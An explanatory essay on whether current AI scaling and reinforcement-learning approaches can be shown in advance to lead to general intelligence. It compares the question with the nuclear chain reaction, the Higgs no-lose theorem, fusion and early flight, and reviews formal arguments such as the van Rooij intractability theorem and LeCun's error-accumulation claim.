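# Can we know in advance whether current AI approaches are on the right track, and what evidence could settle it?

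## What it means for AI research to be on the right track

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that can do most intellectual work at or above human level, including work it wasn't prepared for. Several large companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, aim to build it. Nearly all of them train very large neural networks on very large amounts of data and then refine the result. Some researchers expect this approach to reach AGI within a few years with only minor changes, while others expect it to yield useful products for a long time but never AGI.

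Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta and similar firms invest more than $300 billion a year in AI infrastructure, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of forecasting methods from the research organisation RAND. They are investing before anyone knows whether current approaches are on the right track. Whether we can know in advance depends partly on what "on the right track" means, and people use the phrase for several different claims.

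### How current systems work

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a huge set of adjustable numbers, its weights. *Pretraining* starts with random weights. The network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or word fragment). The training procedure then shifts the weights slightly so that the token that actually came next would have been more probable. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. As developers add computation, the average error, or loss, falls roughly as a power law, L ≈ aC^(−b), where L is the loss, C is the computation, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. Each doubling of C therefore multiplies the loss by the same factor. Similar laws hold for the amount of data and the number of weights. Scaling means increasing all three.

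Breadth of data matters as well as quantity. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave an example in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. OpenAI's first GPT model learned from a narrow body of literary text and did poorly on other kinds of writing. Its successor learned from a wide range of web text and could continue the pattern in a list of house sizes and prices, in effect performing a rough linear regression that nobody had taught it.

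A pretrained network can continue text plausibly, but that is different from doing what somebody asks. Developers therefore add *reinforcement learning*, or training by trial and reward. The model attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a score, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In mathematics and programming, a computer can score attempts by checking the answer or running the code. For a letter or a summary, developers rely on human preferences or on a second model that imitates those preferences. Some companies also build practice environments in which a model learns to use a spreadsheet or a web browser. Amodei told Patel that results on many such tasks rise with the logarithm of training time, so each tenfold increase in training time produces roughly the same gain. Patel pointed out that nobody has published a scaling law for reinforcement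 learning like the one for pretraining.

Two more ingredients come in after training. A model can write out long intermediate working before it answers, trying an approach, checking it and starting again. This *reasoning at the time of use* takes more computation per question and yields more correct answers on hard ones. With *tools*, the same model can search the web, run programs or operate a computer, reading each result before taking the next step. The weights normally stay fixed throughout. The model therefore keeps what it picks up during a task only while that remains in its context (the text it can take in at once), unless someone saves notes for it or trains it again. Several critics base their arguments on this limit.

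### What counts as general intelligence

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition depends on a system's output, regardless of how the system acquired its skills. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* presented it alongside several rival definitions in 2024.

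Other definitions are based on the range of a system's mental abilities. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, defines artificial general intelligence as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a Chinese news report. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues made a similar idea measurable in 2025 by comparing machines with a well-educated adult in ten areas, including reasoning, memory and perception. Sarma and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% on this scale and GPT-5 scored 57%, with critical deficits in long-term memory.

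A third kind of definition concerns learning. François Chollet, who created the ARC series of reasoning puzzles, argued in 2019 that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. By this definition, a high score is weak evidence of intelligence if the system needed enormous amounts of practice to reach it.

Whether a model counts as AGI can depend on which definition is used. Suppose a company trains a model on each common office job in turn until it outperforms the staff at most of them. The model would meet, or nearly meet, OpenAI's definition. It would fall short by Hendrycks's measure if it still could not remember what happened last week. It may show little by Chollet's, because it needed a fresh round of training for every skill. Two people could therefore describe this model correctly and still disagree about whether current approaches lead to AGI.

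Definitions of AGI also differ on whether it includes physical skills. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that common definitions dropped these skills once it became clear that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. A robot's failure to fold laundry therefore counts against current approaches only under the older definitions. Forecasts also depend on wording. In one survey of AI researchers, the median date for "full automation of labor" was 69 years later than the median date for "high-level machine intelligence". Some computer scientists hold that language models are already generally intelligent, while the psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that general intelligence does not exist in machines or in people.

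### Four claims in one phrase

Even when the goal is fixed, "on the right track" can mean four things. *Continuation* is the claim that measured capabilities will keep improving under current approaches. *Sufficiency* is the claim that current approaches, with only incremental changes, will reach general intelligence. *Necessity* is the claim that any workable route has to include them. The fourth is the comparative claim that current approaches are the best of the routes now open.

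Sarma and colleagues distinguish between whether AI progress will continue (continuation) and whether it is heading for the right destination (sufficiency), and they treat this distinction as the central disagreement in AGI forecasting. Their review synthesizes other people's work, and they state that language models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) drafted most of its text while human researchers directed, checked and revised it. The distinction rests on its own logic, so it doesn't matter who drafted it, but the review's summaries of individuals' views need checking. For instance, it still describes Yann LeCun as Meta's chief AI scientist, though he had told Mark Zuckerberg in November 2025 that he was leaving.

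Sarma and colleagues also sort opinion into two camps, "continuation and sufficiency" and "plateau and insufficiency". This division obscures an important position, that progress will continue but won't be enough. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, took this position in November 2025, when he wrote that scaling would keep producing improvements but that something important would still be missing. Sarma and colleagues observe that both sides expect further gains on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems. Another record score would therefore support continuation without counting against Sutskever's view.

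A person can likewise accept that current approaches are sufficient but deny that they are necessary. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, expects "powerful AI" to be probably similar to today's language models, but allows that it might have a different architecture or be trained differently. Tim Genewein (2026), in *What comes after AGI?*, also lists scaling and a change of paradigm as separate pathways, though for the later step from AGI to superintelligence.

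A researcher can also accept that current methods are necessary and deny that the present course is the best one. She might think that any general system will need a network with broad pretraining, because nothing else supplies so much knowledge, and still argue that the next billion dollars should go to better memory instead of a larger model. The comparative claim also doesn't imply success, because current approaches could be better than every known alternative and still fail.

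Current AI approaches could be sufficient directly, if current systems become generally intelligent themselves, or indirectly, if those systems fall short but are good enough at research to discover the method that works. Sarma and colleagues describe a strong form of scepticism that denies both possibilities. On this view, the missing architecture would require conceptual leaps that current systems cannot reliably produce, so people would have to invent it.

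It is harder to say what counts as "incremental changes." Large-scale reinforcement learning, for example, was an addition to the pretraining recipe. Amodei regards it as a continuation of the same approach, since his hypothesis always covered any training objective that responds to scale. A critic could reply that pretraining alone was not enough and that its defenders broadened the recipe. Unless both sides agree beforehand which changes would count as a new method, each can claim the next success as evidence for its view.

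### Three standards for "settled"

People who ask whether the matter can be settled in advance also differ over how much certainty they want. The strictest standard is deductive proof, in which the conclusion follows from stated premises. A proof that some class of systems must fail, or can succeed, would settle the question for any system that satisfies its premises. Critics could still dispute whether the systems companies build satisfy them.

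A less strict standard is evidence strong enough to bring informed people who began on different sides to the same view. Science mostly works by this standard, but the dispute over sufficiency does not meet it. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, working in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will arrive and how dangerous it will be. They think the most useful evidence would be performance on truly unfamiliar tasks by models whose training runs cost $10 billion or more. They add that nobody has yet worked out how to design tests that separate real generalisation from skilful recombination of training data.

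The most practical standard is enough confidence to act, and how much is enough depends on the decision. Sarma and colleagues point out that defence planners prepare for plausible and serious contingencies without first agreeing on their probability. A government might reasonably draw up an emergency plan for a possibility it rates at 10%, while a pension fund would want far better odds before staking its assets on the same event. Two people who accept the same forecast can still choose differently because their aims and tolerance for loss differ.

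Because this standard depends on stakes, rivals can meet it at the same time. Anthropic spends heavily on scaling, and LeCun's investors have reportedly put $1 billion into an alternative. Both decisions may be sensible, and neither shows who is right about sufficiency. Sarma and colleagues similarly argue that big technology firms' spending is an implicit forecast, but that the biggest spenders often make the boldest predictions too, and some may spend only because they fear a competitor will get there first.

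### Who holds which view in late 2026

Amodei is among the most prominent defenders of sufficiency. He told Patel that he had held the same hypothesis since 2017. In his view, a few things matter, chiefly computation, the quantity and breadth of data, the length of training and an objective that keeps working at scale, while clever new techniques matter very little. He put the chance of "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90%. He attributed about half of his remaining doubt to wars and other upheavals, and the rest to tasks whose results are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. In September 2026, in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI*, he called the pace of development a warning sign that the industry needs to slow down. That remark is about continuation, and someone who rejects sufficiency could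 agree with it.

LeCun is the best-known advocate of new principles. He left Meta to build AMI Labs, and *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports his view that language models are useful but will not lead to real intelligence. AMI is working on "world models", systems that learn to predict what happens in physical surroundings, including the results of their own actions. LeCun repeated the case in a speech in Seoul on 12 October 2026, which the Chinese technology site IT之家 covered in *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). He granted that language models excel at programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, but said that most information about the real world is much less predictable. He observed that a teenager learns to drive with a few hours of practice, while no company has a car that can drive itself everywhere. This position is separate from his older argument about accumulating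 errors. Because he grants that language models excel at mathematics, even spectacular results there do not count against it, but success at unfamiliar physical tasks by a system built in the current way would.

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, doubts that language models are the right thing to scale, although Amodei cites Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* as a statement of much the same hypothesis as his own. Patel, who had interviewed Sutton in 2025, paraphrased his argument without vouching for the paraphrase. He said that a system with the core of human learning would not need billions of dollars of data and special practice environments to learn to use Excel. Amodei accepts that models train on trillions of tokens while no human reads trillions of words, and he calls this a real puzzle. He guesses that it does not matter, because pretraining does some of what evolution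 did for the human brain and because a trained model adapts quickly to information in its context. The two men therefore disagree mainly about how the evidence bears on the goal, and less about the evidence itself.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, doubts that deep learning will be enough. Based on his 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", Sarma and colleagues place him at the sceptical end of those who expect a change of paradigm. Chollet co-founded a laboratory, Ndea, in 2025 to combine deep learning with program synthesis, the automatic search for short programs that solve a problem. He keeps neural networks as a component, so he considers deep learning useful but insufficient.

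Hassabis stands between the camps because his forecast for AGI is close to Amodei's, but he thinks today's models lack abilities that AGI would need. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon'* reports that in October 2026 he shortened his forecast from 3–5 years to 2–3. In the same interview, according to the Ukrainian site InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»* (2026), he said that AGI would have to differ from today's models in its ability to think consistently and offer original ideas. In June he had named two further gaps, memory and the physical world. On memory, the Chinese outlet 图灵人工智能's *让AI像爱因斯坦？* (2026) reports his view that longer contexts will not be enough, and that agents must also consolidate what they learn and not forget it. On the physical world, AI科技大本营's *“现代AI九成突破都来自我们！”面对核心团队被挖，谷歌DeepMind掌门人的回应挺硬* (2026) reports that he doubts models that improve themselves through text and code alone can reach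 AGI.

Sutskever is also in the middle, somewhat nearer to the critics. In late 2025 he told Patel that the field was returning to an age of research after an age of scaling, because models generalise far worse than people do. He expects very large computers to remain part of that research.

Someone can expect AGI soon without believing that current approaches are sufficient. Hassabis can expect it by 2029 because he expects researchers to develop the missing parts by then. He agrees with Amodei if better memory and a grasp of physics count as incremental changes, but he is closer to LeCun if they count as new principles.

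## Projects whose success could be shown before they finished

Physicists have sometimes been able to show that a project would succeed before they finished it, as they did with the first nuclear reactor. Before the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) started up, they could show that it would find something new, though not what. In fusion research, they know what it takes to get more energy out of the fuel than goes in, but not what it takes to sell electricity at a good price. We can judge claims about AI against what physicists had to know in each case.

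### The nuclear chain reaction

A uranium nucleus that absorbs a neutron may split, releasing energy and a few more neutrons, which may split other nuclei. In *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official account of the atomic bomb project, Smyth wrote that the whole success or failure of the work on uranium depended on the multiplication factor k, the number of new neutrons that fission produces for each neutron present at the start. If a pile of uranium and graphite starts with 100 free neutrons, some will leak out, and the graphite, the impurities or the uranium itself will absorb others without fission. k is 1.05 if the rest produce 105 new neutrons through fission, and 0.99 if they produce only 99.

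A pile sustains itself only if k, the average number of neutrons that each neutron produces in the next round of fission, is at least 1. After g rounds, N neutrons become N × k^g. If k is 1.05, 100 neutrons become about 13,000 after 100 rounds, and the reaction keeps growing until something stops it. If k is 0.99, they dwindle to about 37 over the same number of rounds, and the reaction dies out.

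For some time nobody knew whether a real pile could sustain a chain reaction. In August 1940 George Pegram, who led the work at Columbia University, wrote that the chain reaction was "not definitely proven" but was even further from being disproven. In autumn 1941 Enrico Fermi reported a k of about 0.87. His colleagues agreed that purer materials and a better arrangement would raise it, but none of them could say with certainty that it would pass 1. By the end of that year, according to Smyth, they understood the general theory almost completely, but they still did not know whether any materials they could obtain would bring k to the value they needed.

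Fermi could measure k without a working reactor. His group built piles that were too small to sustain a reaction, put a neutron source near the bottom and measured how the number of neutrons fell with height. The number shrinks exponentially, by a factor of about 2.7 over some distance b. Leakage through the sides makes it shrink fast, while fission replaces some of the lost neutrons and slows the decline. Because the physicists could calculate the leakage from the pile's width, they could subtract it and work out k for an infinitely large pile of the same design. Fermi (1952), in *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*, set out the calculation, which comes down to

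k = 1 + L²(2π²/a² − 1/b²),

where a is the effective width of the pile and L is a measured length that describes how far neutrons travel before something absorbs them. In one test pile a was 256.9 cm, b was 62.74 cm and L² was 712 cm². Had k been exactly 1, b would have been 57.8 cm. The neutrons faded more slowly than that, and the formula gives a k of 1.032.

Better materials raised k. The figure of 0.87 came from commercial uranium oxide with 2–5% impurities. Smyth records that by May 1942 suppliers were delivering oxide with less than 1% impurities, and k was about 0.98. In July a pile of still purer oxide gave 1.007, the first value above 1. Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago laboratory, had predicted on 1 July that highly purified oxide and graphite would give 1.04 to 1.05 if the builders removed the air, because nitrogen absorbs neutrons. Later test piles gave 1.032 and 1.039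 for oxide, depending on the grade of graphite, and 1.07 for uranium metal.

The group also checked the theory it used to calculate k from these measurements. They varied the purity of the oxide, the size of the lumps and the spacing between them. They built piles of the same design in different sizes. If the leakage calculation was right, these piles would give different neutron counts but the same k for an infinite pile. Smyth reports that all these experiments strengthened the group's confidence in the calculated value.

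In October and November 1942, Fermi's team built the full pile, layer by layer, in a squash court at the University of Chicago. As it grew, they tracked the ratio R²/A, where R is the pile's effective radius and A is the neutron activity at its centre. This ratio would have stayed constant if k for the material had been exactly 1, but with k above 1 it had to fall, reaching zero at the size where the reaction sustains itself. Fermi's table gives 390 at layer 15, 149 at layer 36, 52 at layer 47 and 25 at layer 51. A straight line through the last two figures reaches zero near layer 55. Fermi put the critical point at about layer 56, the builders stopped at layer 57, and on 2 December the reaction sustained itself. With all the neutron absorbers removed, the finished pile's effective k, which accounts for leakage, was about 1.0006.

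The forecast was slightly off. According to Smyth, the pile became critical at three quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates required. Fermi found that the value of k measured in the test piles had been too low by 0.003 or 0.004. Errors that small could not have overturned a prediction based on an average k of about 1.05.

The physicists had good evidence that the reactor would work about five months before it ran, and a shortage of pure uranium and graphite was the main cause of the delay. *Computations Forecast Success*, a historical account, describes how the Manhattan District, which ran the bomb project, was already negotiating with the du Pont company over a $350 million plant based on the still unproved pile. The value of k settled whether a chain reaction was possible, but not whether chemists could separate plutonium from the spent uranium or whether a bomb would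 work.

### The Higgs no-lose theorem

Particle physicists had a different sort of assurance before they built the LHC, called a no-lose theorem. Wulzer (2019), in *Behind the Standard Model*, defines this as a mathematical argument from established laws that guarantees a discovery if an experiment can reach high enough energy. He calls such guarantees exceptional in the history of science.

The theorem for the Higgs boson concerns W bosons, the particles that carry part of the weak nuclear force. Physicists can calculate how likely two W bosons are to scatter off each other. Without a Higgs boson, the main term in the calculation grows roughly as E²/v², where E is the energy of the collision and v is a constant, 246 GeV, that physicists knew from the strength of the weak force. (A GeV is a billion electronvolts, and a TeV is a thousand GeV.) At high enough energy the calculated probability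 therefore passes 1, which is impossible for a real probability. A Higgs boson adds a term that cancels the growth, as long as the boson is not too heavy. Lee, Quigg and Thacker (1977), in *Weak Interactions at Very High Energies*, worked out the limit on its mass M:

M² ≤ 8π√2 / (3G),

where G is the Fermi constant, the standard measure of the weak force's strength. This gives a mass of about 1 TeV. Wulzer uses a looser criterion, 4πv, and gets about 3 TeV.

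So either there was a Higgs boson lighter than about 1 TeV, or W bosons would begin to interact strongly at around that energy and produce new effects. *Physics searches at the LHC* (2009), a review written before the discovery, explains that real probabilities never exceed 1, with or without a Higgs boson, so a calculated probability above 1 means that the usual method of approximation has stopped working. Nobody knew exactly how W bosons would behave once it failed, but physicists expected the new effects to be large enough for the LHC to detect, so the guarantee rested partly on a proof and partly on this well-founded expectation.

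This argument was one of the most important reasons for choosing the LHC's energy, according to *A new Higgs effective field theory and the new no-lose theorem* (2021). The collider found the Higgs boson in 2012 at 125 GeV. Fischer (2025), in *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments*, notes that there was no overwhelming consensus beforehand that the particle would be found. Physicists largely agreed that ruling out the particle would also advance the field, and some thought that result would be more interesting.

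A no-lose theorem also helps researchers interpret failed searches. Many physicists expected the top quark to be much lighter than it is, and searches at several colliders failed to find it. Wulzer recalls that nobody considered giving up, because a similar calculation showed that the top quark, or something else that played the same role, had to appear below about 3 TeV. Physicists eventually found it at 173 GeV. Without that limit, each failed search would have been a reason to doubt that there was anything to find.

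The guarantee of finding something new ended with the discovery of the Higgs boson. Once the theory included it, the calculations no longer broke down at any energy a collider could reach. The one remaining theorem of this kind concerns gravity and only requires something new below about 10¹⁹ GeV. *Blois 2019* (2019), a conference summary, accepts that the LHC might find the Higgs boson and nothing else. The collider's success did not guarantee another discovery, because the earlier guarantee had come from a specific gap in the theory.

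### Fusion

Fusion reactors aim to release energy by joining light nuclei, usually deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. The fuel has to be extremely hot, and heating it takes energy. In 1955 John Lawson worked out the conditions under which fusion would release more energy than the heating used. *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2021) presents his reasoning as a balance between heating and cooling. Fusion heats the fuel through fast charged particles that stay in it, and radiation cools it. Both rates rise with the square of the density, so the temperature alone determines which is larger. Below 4.3 keV, or about 50 million °C, the fuel always radiates more energy than it gains from fusion.

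Heat also leaks away by conduction. If n is the density of the fuel, T its temperature and τ the time it takes to lose its heat, the balance for a steadily running reactor becomes

nτ = 3T / [(f + 1/Q)⟨σv⟩ε/4 − C√T].

Here Q is the gain, the fusion energy divided by the heating energy that the fuel absorbs. f is the share of fusion energy in charged particles, ⟨σv⟩ measures how readily the nuclei fuse at temperature T, ε is the energy from one reaction, and C√T is the radiation loss. Anyone who picks a temperature and a gain can calculate the density and confinement time required. The Lawson criterion usually means the conditions for ignition, where the fuel heats itself without outside heating.

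Multiplying both sides by T gives the triple product, nTτ, which researchers use as a single measure of progress. At 14 keV, deuterium-tritium fuel requires a triple product of at least 4.6 × 10²⁰ m⁻³ keV s to break even (Q = 1) and 2.9 × 10²¹ to ignite.

A single score loses information, though. Wurzel and Hsu (2025), in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, warn that a higher density can make up for a shorter confinement time but neither can make up for the wrong temperature. One American experiment, MagLIF, reached a triple product on the break-even line of their chart but was not at break-even, because the line assumes a temperature of about 20 keV and MagLIF's fuel was at 2.6 keV. At the National Ignition Facility in California, the shots with the highest energy gain have a lower triple product because the burning fuel blows itself apart sooner.

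Fusion first passed break-even at the National Ignition Facility. Its lasers heat a small metal cylinder, which gives off x-rays that crush a peppercorn-sized capsule of fuel. On 5 December 2022 the lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules (MJ) and the fuel released about 3.15 MJ, a gain of 1.5, as reported in Physics Today's *National Ignition Facility surpasses long-awaited fusion milestone* (2022). On 7 April 2025 the fuel released 8.6 MJ from 2.08 MJ of laser energy, a gain of 4.13, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026), which runs the facility.

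Researchers had known all along what conditions the fuel must reach, but they could not reliably predict which capsule and which laser pulse would produce them. They therefore could not tell when, or even whether, this facility would cross the threshold. It missed its original target date of 2012. In 2016 the government agency in charge doubted that it would ever succeed, and many scientists thought its lasers were too weak to overcome instabilities in the implosion. Its researchers later discovered that they had been overlooking important defects in the capsules.

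Affordable power is a harder goal, and its threshold is unclear. Each shot in 2022 drew about 300 MJ from the grid, so the fusion energy was about 1% of what the lasers consumed. The same lasers would need a gain of nearly 150 just to produce as much energy as they drew. Wurzel and Hsu estimate that practical power will probably need a gain of at least 20 in reactors that hold the fuel with magnets, and at least 100 in those that crush it. A power station also has to be cheap enough, reliable and acceptable to the public, which Wurzel and Hsu consider equally important. Most private fusion companies have chosen designs with weaker measured performance because they expect those designs to be easier to make affordable and acceptable to the public. The best-performing design so far may therefore not be the first to produce commercial power.

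Forecasts about SPARC, a magnetic fusion machine under construction in Massachusetts, are divided in the same way. Writing for the company building SPARC, Shankland (2026) predicts in *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* that it will be the next machine to produce net fusion energy. Trabish (2026) reports in *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round* that the machine is about 80% complete, but that experts still disagree about how soon fusion could become a commercial technology.

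### What a linking theory does

In all these cases people relied on a *linking theory*, a tested theory they could use to work out what value of an early measurement would mean the goal was within reach. Such a theory needs support from evidence other than the success it predicts. Fermi's group had tested theirs on a long series of small piles, and the Higgs argument drew on laws that physicists had established in other experiments.

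Much of the value of measuring k, the neutron reproduction factor, came from knowing that a self-sustaining reaction requires a k above 1. Between autumn 1941 and May 1942, k rose from 0.87 to 0.98. Someone who had only those two numbers could have expected the rise to continue, or to level off at 0.99 once the last impurities were gone. They also wouldn't have seen much difference between 0.98 and 1.007, although only a pile with the higher value can sustain a reaction, if it is large enough.

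A full forecast also requires predicting how what the builders control will affect the quantity they measure. In the Chicago group, Compton could predict what purer materials would do to k, and he was roughly right. The laser physicists had a threshold but couldn't reliably predict how close the next design would come to it.

Nuclear physics may be unusually simple, and there may never be a single number that predicts success in AI the way k predicted a chain reaction in uranium. In that case, nobody could use such a number to show in advance that an AI approach will succeed, but the approach could still succeed or fail.

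### Powered flight

The Wright brothers flew in December 1903 with much less theory than Fermi had. A good mathematical theory of lift for real wings came only in the following decades. The brothers used an engineer's formula in which lift depends on the wing's area, the square of the airspeed, a general constant and a coefficient for the wing's shape and angle. Their 1901 glider produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated from published figures. They concluded that the accepted constant was much too high, and they built a small wind tunnel to measure the lift and drag of model wings. Their 1902 glider, designed from the new figures, flew about as well as they had calculated. They then worked out how much power a heavier machine would need to stay in the air, looked for an engine of at least 8 horsepower, and ended up building one that gave about 12.

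The Wrights had a linking theory, though a shallow one. They knew a plane needed enough power to overcome drag at flying speed, and they had tested the formula behind that threshold on gliders. They could state the threshold without being able to fully explain why a wing generates lift.

Their rival Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, relied more on enlarging a design that already worked. His unmanned steam-powered models flew more than half a mile in 1896. His full-size machine fell into the Potomac River twice in late 1903, the second time nine days before the Wrights flew. Langley blamed the launching gear, but later engineers have mostly blamed a frame too weak for its size. A spectator in 1896 could have correctly concluded from the models that powered flight was coming, but would have been wrong to expect it from a larger copy of them.

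People can also succeed with a mistaken theory. In 1783 the Montgolfier brothers launched the first hot-air balloons to carry passengers, while wrongly believing that their fire produced a special light gas. The lack of a linking theory therefore removes one way of knowing beforehand that current AI approaches will work, but it is no evidence that they will fail.

### Candidates in AI

Scaling laws let AI researchers estimate a model's prediction loss before they train it, somewhat as Compton could predict what better materials would do. But no tested theory gives the loss at which a network becomes generally intelligent. The two sides disagree about whether even a model that predicted text as well as possible could cope with work it wasn't prepared for. Comparing training computation with the human brain's gives a threshold of sorts, but estimates of the brain's computation differ by several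 orders of magnitude, and nobody knows whether networks trained by current methods need as much computation as a brain, far more or far less. The time horizon, the length of task (in skilled human working time) that a system completes at a stated success rate, is closer to the goal because it measures useful work. A forecaster could define general intelligence as a horizon of a month or a year, but no established theory connects success on the measured tasks with success on unfamiliar ones.

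How serious this gap is depends on the definition of general intelligence. If it means outperforming people at most economically valuable work, as in OpenAI's charter, researchers could test systems on one occupation after another and count those in which the systems did better. That would show how many occupations remained, but not whether the same methods would work for them. This goal also has the same difficulty as affordable fusion power, because which work counts as valuable depends partly on prices, and AI itself may change them. If general intelligence means learning new skills as efficiently as people do, human performance provides a natural threshold. Researchers would then need a reliable law for how that efficiency changes as they scale up current systems, and they do not have one.

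AI has no equivalent of the Higgs guarantee either. Such an argument would have to show that a training run of some known size must produce general intelligence or a clear sign of what is missing. But a run could disappoint for many reasons, including poor data, a software fault, too little reinforcement learning or a real limit of the approach, and researchers might be unable to tell which.

A linking theory for AI could work without being as deep as nuclear physics. A measured relation like the Wrights' wind-tunnel tables might be enough, if it had correctly predicted, over several generations of models, which unfamiliar jobs the next model could do.

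## Theoretical arguments that current methods must fail or can succeed

A mathematical proof could settle the dispute over current AI approaches without a linking theory. If a proof showed that training on data cannot produce general intelligence, it would not matter how fast test scores were rising. Researchers on both sides have offered such arguments. Their mathematics is mostly sound, and the disputes are about whether it applies to the systems companies build.

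### The claim that learning human behaviour is intractable

The most formal argument against current methods comes from van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build human-like AI by machine learning under ideal conditions. The engineer has error-free data, can use any learning method, including ones not yet invented, and knows that a program that behaves like a person exists.

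The data are pairs of a situation s, written as a string of n bits, and a behaviour b. For each situation there is a set B_s of things a person might do, out of a larger set B of possible behaviours. The engineer has to find a program, no longer than K bits, for an algorithm A that satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

The fraction on the right is the success rate of random guessing. If a person might do any of 2 out of 8 possible things, guessing works 25% of the time. The algorithm only has to beat guessing by a margin ε(n), which can be tiny as long as it shrinks no faster than 1/n^d for some fixed d. The engineer only has to succeed with a probability that meets the same modest standard.

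Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning. Their Ingenia Theorem states that it is intractable, meaning that no method solves it in a number of steps that grows only as a fixed power of n. Even for short strings, with n at 100, n³ is a million, while 2^n is about 10³⁰.

The proof of the theorem uses an artificial puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver receives n-bit strings, each labeled 0 or 1, with a guarantee that either some efficient program of at most k bits predicts every label, or no program of that length does noticeably better than a coin toss. The solver has to decide which is true. Hirahara proved in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (2022) that this puzzle is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check.

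Suppose a fast learner for AI-by-Learning existed. Someone could give it the strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours", run it several times, and test the best program it produced on fresh samples. If that program beat chance, a perfect program must exist; if it didn't, no perfect program exists. The learner would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which Hirahara's result rules out.

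The result assumes that P ≠ NP, which implies that no fast algorithm can solve NP-hard problems. Almost all computer scientists accept this assumption, but nobody has proved it. Because the learner and the proof both use random choices, the theorem strictly needs a slightly stronger assumption, that fast randomised algorithms cannot solve these problems either.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that looks human-like until someone tests it rigorously. They accept that the mind may be a kind of computation, but argue that nobody could find the right program by learning from examples.

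### Why the theorem does not cover human behaviour

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, replied that the argument informally describes the data as coming from people, but its proof requires the learner to cope with any data that a fast program could generate, including strings that have nothing to do with people. A method could learn human behaviour well but fail on those strings. It then couldn't be used to solve Perfect-vs-Chance, and the proof would not reach its contradiction.

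He points out that the proof uses no facts about people, so a reader can replace "human behaviour" with "the labels in ImageNet", a large collection of photographs, and every step still works. It would follow that learning to classify those photographs is intractable, yet neural networks learned to do it in 2012. By the same proof, learning to tell dark images from bright ones would also be intractable.

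Real behaviour is highly structured. A person's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and the scenes people respond to contain objects and surfaces rather than random dots. Guerzhoy compares the mistake to one about SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of logical conditions can all be true together. SAT is NP-complete, but a fast method exists for lists in which each condition involves only two variables, so showing that a particular list is hard requires examining that list.

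Hirahara's own remarks suggest another limit. In his hard cases, it is easy to find some program that fits the data, using the method students use to solve simultaneous equations, but hard to decide whether a sufficiently short one exists. An engineer who could use a somewhat longer program would predict the labels well. AI companies also have limited memory, but they choose how large to make their models and don't need the smallest one that works.

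Van Rooij and colleagues defend their result as a lower bound on the difficulty of the real problem, because real engineers have worse data and face a messier task than the hypothetical Dr. Ingenia. Guerzhoy answers that they simplified the problem in some ways but may have made it harder by allowing arbitrary data. The real problem could therefore be easier than the idealised one.

A repaired proof would need to define human-like behaviour mathematically and account for *inductive bias*, a learner's built-in tendency to find some patterns more readily than others. For instance, image-recognition networks often detect the same small features in every part of a picture, which suits photographs. Restricting the proof to a hard subset of human behaviour, such as people carrying out encryption by hand, may not avoid either problem. The task may become easy to learn if the data include their written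 working, and if the data leave out a secret key, no human observer could learn it either.

Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved the opposite. The theorem still counts against the view that machine learning must succeed whatever human behaviour is like, and van Rooij and colleagues were partly arguing against claims that AGI is inevitable. But it gives no reason to expect a particular method to fail on the data people actually produce.

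### Accumulating errors

LeCun's best-known mathematical argument is much shorter. A language model writes one token at a time, and each choice depends on the tokens before it. On a slide for a talk at Harvard in March 2024, LeCun (2024) used e for the probability that any token takes the text outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n.

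LeCun added that the problem was "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He repeated the claim in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls Auto-Regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

If e is 0.01 and n is 1,000, the probability of success is about one in 23,000. If the system catches and repairs 99% of its errors, the effective error rate falls to 0.0001 and the probability rises to 0.90. Repair at this rate only delays the decline, because the probability falls to 0.37 at 10,000 tokens and 0.00005 at 100,000. The probability reaches one half at a length of about 0.69 divided by the effective error rate, so cutting that rate to a tenth makes the length ten times greater.

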